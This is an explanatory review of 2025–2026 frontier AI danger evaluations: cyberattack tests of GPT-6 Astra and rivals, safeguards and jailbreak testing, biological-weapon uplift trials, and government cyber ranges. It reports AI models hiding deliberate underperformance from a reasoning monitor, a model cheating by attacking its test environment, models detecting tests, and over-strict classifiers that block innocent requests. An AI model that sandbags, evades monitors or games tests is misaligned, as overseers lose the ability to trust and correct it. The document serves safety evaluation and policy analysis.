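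OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on real products. They gave it common research tools and the source code for a widely used browser and for the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls access to the machine. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or point the model towards promising code. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI did not name the products, and it reported the flaws to the companies that make them.

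The security company Irregular tested Astra independently and got more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for Sol. Astra exploited some severe flaws, including one in a popular cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven challenges in the most difficult group.

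That result is hard to reconcile with a threshold about "many hardened" systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have got better results by letting the model direct up to 64 subordinate agents for a day or more. OpenAI has shown convincingly that Astra can break into some very well-protected software unaided. It has published less evidence that Astra can do so in many critical systems, and the classification relies partly on extrapolating from a browser and a kernel. That seems reasonable given how quickly Astra succeeded on both.

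### OpenAI's case for releasing a Critical model

OpenAI's policy required safeguards against two dangers, malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes without anybody's permission.

OpenAI relied first on Astra's refusals to stop malicious users. In the cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, but this gap probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI says it generated its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts with programs meant to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. The company took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in training, to test whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

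Several classifiers back up the refusals. Some monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and pause the answer if it seems to be turning harmful. A second system then decides whether to block it. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version of Astra that refuses most requests with both offensive and defensive uses. OpenAI also searched automatically for jailbreaks, using computing power equivalent to at least 200,000 hours on a single high-end chip. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits and added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

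This effort is substantial but has at least two weak points. The system that makes the final decision to block an answer performed only about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, although the model it monitors is now far more capable. OpenAI also acknowledges that an attacker can divide an operation into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts. A test of single requests can't measure how often that would work.

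The limits on access are easier to judge because OpenAI published figures for them. It runs a programme called Daybreak for security professionals, with one tier, Blue, for defensive work and another, Red, for simulating attacks. Users of the ordinary version of Astra could complete only 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove a flaw was real, compared with 92% for users with Blue access. But Blue users got full answers to only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. The public therefore received a model with most of its demonstrated offensive ability blocked, as long as the safeguards hold.

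In case Astra itself misbehaves, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. The monitor does not hold up each step, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. For some requests from software developers, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the task automatically. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that the monitor's false alarms might interrupt work unrelated to security.

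This monitor depends partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

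Astra did this on instruction, but OpenAI reports more reassuring results about what the model does without being told to. The company built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model an extremely hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that such results do not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

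The possibility that a model hid some of its ability during testing doesn't weaken the Critical finding, because a model can't fake an exploit that works. That possibility would weaken any future finding that a model falls short of Critical, which would make it harder for OpenAI to reassure people about later models.

### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that security teams were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI responded with a line of models trained to be better at security work and to refuse less of it. It rated the August version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, High for cyber capability.

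OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and rated it Critical. It is a version of Astra that outperforms the original on most cyber tasks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs many of the world's servers, 588 of them previously unknown. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the comparable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol as 166. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity.

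Bot Mutiny points out that all the figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The Firefox result has some outside support, because Mozilla judged how serious the flaws were and began fixing them.

OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to admit the rest of that tier within weeks. It never offered the model to the public, and limited it to users whose identity and purpose it had checked. Anyone could use Astra, the other Critical model, which blocks most offensive work. How widely OpenAI released each model depended on how much of its cyberattack ability remained available to users, not on its Critical level.

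GPT-6.2 Astra, the general-purpose successor that OpenAI released in mid-November, is also Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations for that threshold. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of both models on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards switched off.

### One model in two forms

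Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". To deal with this hazard, it offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, as it had done with Mythos Preview in April. It gave everyone else Claude Fable 5, which it says provides no such unique offensive abilities because of its safeguards.

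The most important of these safeguards is a set of classifiers that Anthropic deliberately made too strict. They block requests that are plainly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block a band of requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material. This inconveniences programmers whose ordinary questions trigger a block, though Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they still get an answer.

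Selling two versions is a form of restriction, and it makes a later withdrawal less disruptive. If somebody broke Fable's safeguards badly, Anthropic could take Fable offline while vetted defenders went on using Mythos. But the two models have the same underlying abilities, so a universal jailbreak of Fable would give an attacker something close to Mythos without a background check. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, although nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5 by the end of June. The jailbreak that led the US government to force both models offline that month was much narrower.

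Anthropic has reached these decisions without a threshold like OpenAI's. Cyberattack is not among the main threat models in its *Risk Report*, probably because of the history of its policy. The October 2024 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate. Anthropic planned to ask experts how much models would help attackers and defenders, and to consider giving different users different levels of access, as it now does with Fable and Mythos. Because it had no cyber threshold, the company never had to declare, against a definition written in advance, that Mythos was too dangerous for general use, and outsiders have no published threshold to compare its decision with. The omission clearly doesn't mean that Anthropic thinks the ability is minor.

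Google has a formal threshold for help with cyberattacks and a warning line below it. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning line but not the threshold. Its current approach to access is similar to that of its rivals. Shao reports that Google gives vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails through the Fairwind Program.

| Model | Developer's cyber classification | Who can use it |
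|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | General release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | General release; advanced cyber functions for vetted defenders |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Approved Daybreak Red customers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High | General release |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | Vetted defenders |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No level comparable to OpenAI's | General release with strong cyber safeguards |
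| Claude Mythos 5.2 | No level comparable to OpenAI's | Organisations that have passed a check |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No level comparable to OpenAI's | Vetted defenders can use it without cyber guardrails |

### What a demonstrated ability changes

Cyber findings can be more definite than biological ones because testing is much easier. A model can attack a real browser on an isolated computer, and testers know within a day or two whether the attack works. They can't responsibly let a novice finish making a pathogen to find out whether a model helps. Companies usually classify a model as dangerous in biology because they are unsure whether it is, whereas OpenAI based its cyber finding on what it had seen Astra do.

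This removes one objection to withdrawal, that nobody has shown the danger to be real, but others remain. The expected harm from a model still depends on how often its safeguards fail and on what attackers could do with a substitute, and testing an unrestricted model measures neither. Even a working exploit does not cause a disaster by itself, because the attacker needs a target that still runs the flawed software and, for the kernel attacks, an account on the machine.

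Withdrawal would also do more harm in cybersecurity than in biology, because defenders need the same ability as attackers. Somebody has to find a flaw before Mozilla can fix it, and its programmers can judge which repairs are urgent if they know which flaws can be exploited. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders have little time before attackers acquire comparable tools. Every flaw they fix in that time protects users against all attackers, including those who use stolen or freely downloadable models that no developer can switch off. Virologists can use a capable model too, but they cannot send the world's population a vaccine overnight the way a software company can send out a patch.

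The defenders' case is strong for GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos but much weaker for the public release of Astra. The public version completes hardly any of the exploit-writing tasks that defenders need for checking flaws, so most of the defensive benefit comes through Daybreak, which OpenAI could have run without a general release. The justification for the general release is Astra's usefulness for everything else, together with OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are good enough. The defenders' case also applies best to large organisations that can pass a background check. A hospital or a small software project may face the same attackers and wait much longer for access.

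OpenAI's danger scale places little limit on what the company can sell, since it can sell even a model rated Critical, the top level. GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at most cyber tasks but gets the same Critical label, as would a model ten times as capable. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 was stricter as written. It barred the release of any model whose risk stayed above "medium" once safeguards were in place, and barred further development of one that stayed at "critical". Because those scores took safeguards into account, Astra might still have passed, but the rule specified a score that would block a release. The current policy sets no refusal rate or error rate in advance and leaves the company's leaders to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

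The classification did lead OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and to tighten security around the model before any customer had used it. A Critical classification therefore sets a useful condition that a developer must meet before going ahead. It would work as a limit only if OpenAI also said which safeguard failures would make it withdraw a model. An obvious candidate is a universal jailbreak that gave anonymous users access to Astra's full abilities. OpenAI could not then argue that these abilities were only hypothetical, as a developer still might about biological ones.

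## Experiments on how much models add to the risk of biological weapons

Most of the tests behind the biology classifications of 2025 measured what a model could do on its own, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. An attacker would have to turn the model's answers into results, and could fail by asking the wrong question, trusting a wrong answer or contaminating a sample. An uplift trial tests the person and the model together. Researchers divide volunteers into two groups, ideally at random so that neither starts out more skilled. Both groups attempt the same task with access to the internet, but only one also gets a model. The difference between their results is the estimated uplift. Researchers usually switch off the model's safeguards first, so a trial can reveal a dangerous ability but can't measure the risk that remains with the safeguards on, as in the product customers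 use.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic ran such a trial before it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to the model's system card, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The participants came from two outside contractors and did no laboratory work. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

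People with only the internet scored an average of 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. Those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11. Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each model group's average by the internet-only average, which gave 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53.

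Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the ratio was 2.8 or less. It thought a model would create significant additional risk if the ratio was 5 or more, or if scores rose by at least 80 percentage points. Opus 4's ratio was slightly below the lower cut-off, but Anthropic was right not to rely on this because the groups were so small. If the true averages were at opposite ends of the published margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). Neither extreme is likely, but the range includes both cut-offs.

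The upper cut-off was also impossible to reach with this control group. The group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores for everyone with the model would have given a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 75 points. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave its risk uncertain, but it could not show that a model exceeded the upper cut-off.

Every participant, with or without Claude, made mistakes that counted as critical failures. Anthropic later reported that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them. Researchers had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model in a similar 2023 experiment, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models. It also calls written trials "imperfect proxies" for a real attack. A real attacker needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical skills people learn in a laboratory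 and rarely write down.

Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 in which eight people attempted fairly basic procedures. It found no sign that using an AI model helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Eight people were too few to support a firm conclusion, so Anthropic helped sponsor a much larger trial.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that larger trial. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial between June and August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, funded it. They advised on the design but had no authority over it.

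Active Site gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received training only in laboratory safety. They could try each task as often as they liked, but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

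The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results were more favourable to the models. The study had five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and the group with models did better on four of them. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance, the usual standard for treating a result as more than chance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A larger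 share of that group reached each of 21 steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so even this more sensitive method did not rule out that models had no effect.

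These results surprised most of the specialists who had tried to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% without would complete the core tasks. The specialists overestimated both how much models would help and how well novices would do unaided.

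### How both trials can be right

Much of the difference between the two trials' results comes from the scoring. Anthropic gave partial credit for a plan that got some steps right, while Hong and colleagues' main measure counted only people who completed everything. If Anthropic had counted only plans without a critical failure, both of its groups would have scored zero. When Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress, the people with models did better. So in both trials models helped people get further, but few or none of them succeeded completely. The age of the models does not explain the different results, because Opus 4 was available in both trials.

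Models also seem to help more with work at a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices solved biology problems at a computer. Models raised their accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On a test of long written answers in virology, novices with and without models did about equally well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. In Active Site's laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with models became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping them.

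Poor manual skill was not the only obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to examine one step of the DNA task that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people with access to models as having got this step right. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that just 29 of the 56 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

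The age of the models therefore matters a great deal when applying the 2025 result to current products. Rodriguez and colleagues think a trial with newer models could find more uplift, which is plausible but untested. Better advice would remove one cause of failure, but some people would still fail in the laboratory.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. Active Site's trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without models mastered cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But only about one in fifteen of them completed all three core tasks, after eight weeks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Inexperience evidently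 stops most people, but it will stop fewer if models get better at teaching.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

The lack of a significant difference does not show that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. So few people finished that the trial lost much of its statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect.

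The size of the remaining uncertainty can be worked out from the published figures. The estimated ratio between the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, any true ratio in that range is reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose that 6.6% of novices would complete the core tasks unaided. With a model, the rate could then be as low as

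6.6% × 0.24 ≈ 1.6%

or as high as

6.6% × 2.62 ≈ 17%.

Among 1,000 novices, 66 would finish without a model, and the trial is compatible with anywhere from about 16 to about 173 finishing with one. Models could therefore reduce the number who finish by about 50 or increase it by more than 100.

Hong and colleagues calculated that if models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would miss the effect about a quarter of the time.

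The trial is evidence against very large effects. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that would help to guide policy. The top of the interval in the worked example is a gain of about 11 points. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not turn a large share of novices into competent virologists, even though they outscored most experts on written virology tests. The same person reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after the result, which seems about right.

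### Trials with the models of 2026

Developers have since run trials with newer models, but the published results again concern written plans. Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included two trials. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on that assessment, describes the participants as biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons. In one trial, they wrote virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, a companion set of notes, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. People using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, so a difference of one failure may mean little. In the other trial, participants planned for a catastrophic scenario. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to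 work.

In November 2026, the developer Reflection instead compared its model Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one of the two models to write plans for making a known biological agent. Graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. Fewer of the plans written with Beam earned any points, and the best of them scored lower than the best written with Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

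Although this trial was small, its design is more useful for judging a withdrawal than a comparison with the internet, because it estimates Beam's marginal risk. If a larger trial gave the same result, withdrawing Beam would do little to reduce the risk of biological weapons while Kimi K3 remained available. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Training an open-weight model for harm

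A METR author proposes running thorough trials perhaps twice a year, separately from the quick tests before each release. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. The author adds that this reasoning fails for releases that nobody can roll back. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to establish how dangerous the model is before releasing it.

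In 2025, users could train away the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models, so a test of the official version would have shown little about the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do what a capable attacker would do. They assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch.

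OpenAI researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser better. The experiment had no volunteers, so it measured the model's own ability rather than how much it helped people. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on all the others. In further tests by SecureBio, its results were similar to o3's. The model found fewer errors in laboratory protocols than human experts did, even after training aimed at this weakness.

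OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so these results indicated that gpt-oss would stay below High even if someone deliberately trained it for harm. Wallace and colleagues left the formal rating to OpenAI's wider process, but their findings contributed to the decision to release the models. A similar attempt to increase gpt-oss's cyberattack ability made little difference, and the model scored below o3 on every cyber test.

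The comparison with o3 is only partly reassuring, because a model that matched o3 in biology was close to the level at which OpenAI could no longer rule out a High rating. OpenAI had labelled ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, though it was only about as good as o3 on most of SecureBio's tasks. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they used fairly small sets of training data and simple software tools. They did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers who have the weights can keep trying for years, using techniques invented after OpenAI's experiment.

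The researchers also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba. The retrained version was generally the most capable in biology, but only by a small margin on most tests. The comparison probably overstated the marginal risk, because the researchers had not given the rival models the same harmful training. They concluded that the release might add a little to what attackers could do.

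A developer that can't withdraw a model is right to test the worst case, because capability is a much better guide to eventual residual risk for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Assessing only the marginal risk of each open-weight release can also be misleading. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of these releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take freely available models to High or Critical without any one release appearing to make the difference.

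### What trials can show about the models on sale now

Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. METR's author estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, but thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. Developers typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. By December 2026, the models that Active Site tested were well behind products such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

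Because of this delay, the 2025 result is poor evidence that current models are safe, since a newer model might help novices even if an older one did not. The result also gives no evidence that current models are dangerous. If a trial had found that an older model helped novices substantially, that finding would very likely also hold for newer, more capable models.

Trials also cover only some of the people who might misuse a model. Active Site studied only novices, but Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could also significantly help well-resourced attackers. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established protocol for grading a new design. Anthropic's trials with trained biologists partly fill this gap, but they involved only written work.

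Even for novices, a laboratory trial could misjudge how much models help. It may underestimate the effect if participants use models badly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although models can help to diagnose a problem from a photograph. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use them better. A trial could also overestimate the effect. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and it split the work into separate tasks. METR's author says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

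Tests without volunteers are fast enough to run before each release. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support, and in another it carries out part of a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests don't show what a novice could do with the model's help, and the written tests were misleading about this in 2025.

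Even an up-to-date trial that found a large effect would not settle whether to withdraw a hosted model, because the harm would still depend on the model's safeguards and on what other models offer. The same finding about an unreleased open-weight model would be a strong reason not to publish its weights.

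## What government testing institutes have found

Developers ran or helped to pay for most of the tests described so far. Government institutes test some of the same models and have no product to sell. UK AISI, set up in 2023, is part of the British government's science and technology department. US CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its name may have changed again, as UK AISI referred in October 2026 to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

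Both institutes depend on developers' cooperation, and UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Cooperation lets them test a model before its launch and without its classifiers, which ordinary customers can't do. OpenAI says UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers in July 2026. But the tests can be short. UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days and ended on 13 November 2026, four days before OpenAI published the model's system card.

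The institutes usually report what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and leave the developer to decide whether to sell it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. No post listed on its blog between February 2024 and October 2026 has a title or summary recommending that a company hold back or withdraw a model. CAISI does not appear to have publicly made such a recommendation either, although it did check the repaired safeguards of Claude Fable 5 after the shutdown of June 2026. Either institute may have given a developer that advice in private, so the lack of a public recommendation is not evidence that they thought every model safe to sell.

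### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes first published joint tests of frontier models in late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development. In the American testers' trials on 40 public hacking exercises, Claude solved 32.5% and o1 solved 45%, while the best comparison model solved 35%. They also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most attempts.

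Both models were weak by 2026 standards, and the results gave little reason to stop their release. When the institutes reported has since mattered more than what they found. They tested both models before launch but published their findings about four weeks after launch for Claude and two weeks after for o1. UK AISI also tested OpenAI's Astra models before launch and published afterwards in 2026. A developer can act on such findings before releasing a model, but outsiders who think the model should stay off the market learn of them only once customers are using it.

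### Two years of British results

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. The institute wanted to show how fast AI was improving and avoided comparing individual models or developers. The findings therefore help in judging the state of the field but can't settle whether any one product should be on sale.

In biology, UK AISI asked models more than 280 open-ended questions about topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates scored 38%. Models overtook them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. In troubleshooting, which meant explaining why an experiment had gone wrong, the best model scored almost 90% higher than human experts, and every frontier model the institute tested beat them. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts at diagnosing problems,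 such as contamination in a dish, from photographs. Models were still poor at designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, because they could find the pieces online but often assembled them in the wrong order.

The institute also ran an uplift study in which people without scientific training wrote protocols for viral recovery, the production of live virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for those with only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). If one person in ten could write a feasible protocol with only the internet, about one in three could with a model. The effect is large, but it concerns written work, where Anthropic's planning trial had also found substantial help. An AI model graded the protocols, and the institute's staff confirmed only some of them in a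 laboratory.

UK AISI also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. In Active Site's trial, however, models made no significant difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. The two results may be compatible, because the novices who consulted the model more may simply have been more persistent. UK AISI had not yet published most of these laboratory results, so outsiders could not check how much the model contributed.

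UK AISI sorts cyberattack tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best completed half of them, and in 2025 one model became the first to finish a task that normally requires an expert with ten years' experience. But models still did badly at long attacks. UK AISI built a simulated network that an attacker must work through in nine stages, and published results for the first three. Models increasingly completed the easiest of these three stages but rarely completed the other two.

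That weakness did not last. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. The next models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded the faster trend.

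### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

In UK AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, a model gets a goal, such as retrieving a particular piece of data, and must plan and carry out the whole attack without human help. The Last Ones is a 32-step range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. Its designers planted flaws that together form a route to the goal. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off an alert.

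In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 matched that result. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos finished it in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system.

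UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, reviewed the design. The builders did not plant a way into the network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run.

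| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

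An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five hours reported in headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the range, as though the model had outpaced human attackers. No human team attacked the range for comparison.

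UK AISI was struck that the models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

Some of the test conditions helped the models. UK AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. Nobody was monitoring the network, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped detection or kept their access once a security team responded. The models had no passwords, but they started with roughly the access an attacker would have after first breaking in, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit. Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, and UK AISI treats the result as a minimum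 because more computing time or better supporting software often improves a model's performance.

UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical classification of both models, particularly the condition about inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. This evidence from outside the company is valuable because Irregular had seen no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. But it is incomplete, because a network is not fully hardened if it has no defenders and the attacker starts with a foothold. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold, which should show how much the setup error mattered.

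The number of runs is less of a problem. After twelve successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate on this network could still be as low as about 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That lower rate would make little difference to someone who can try again for a few hundred dollars.

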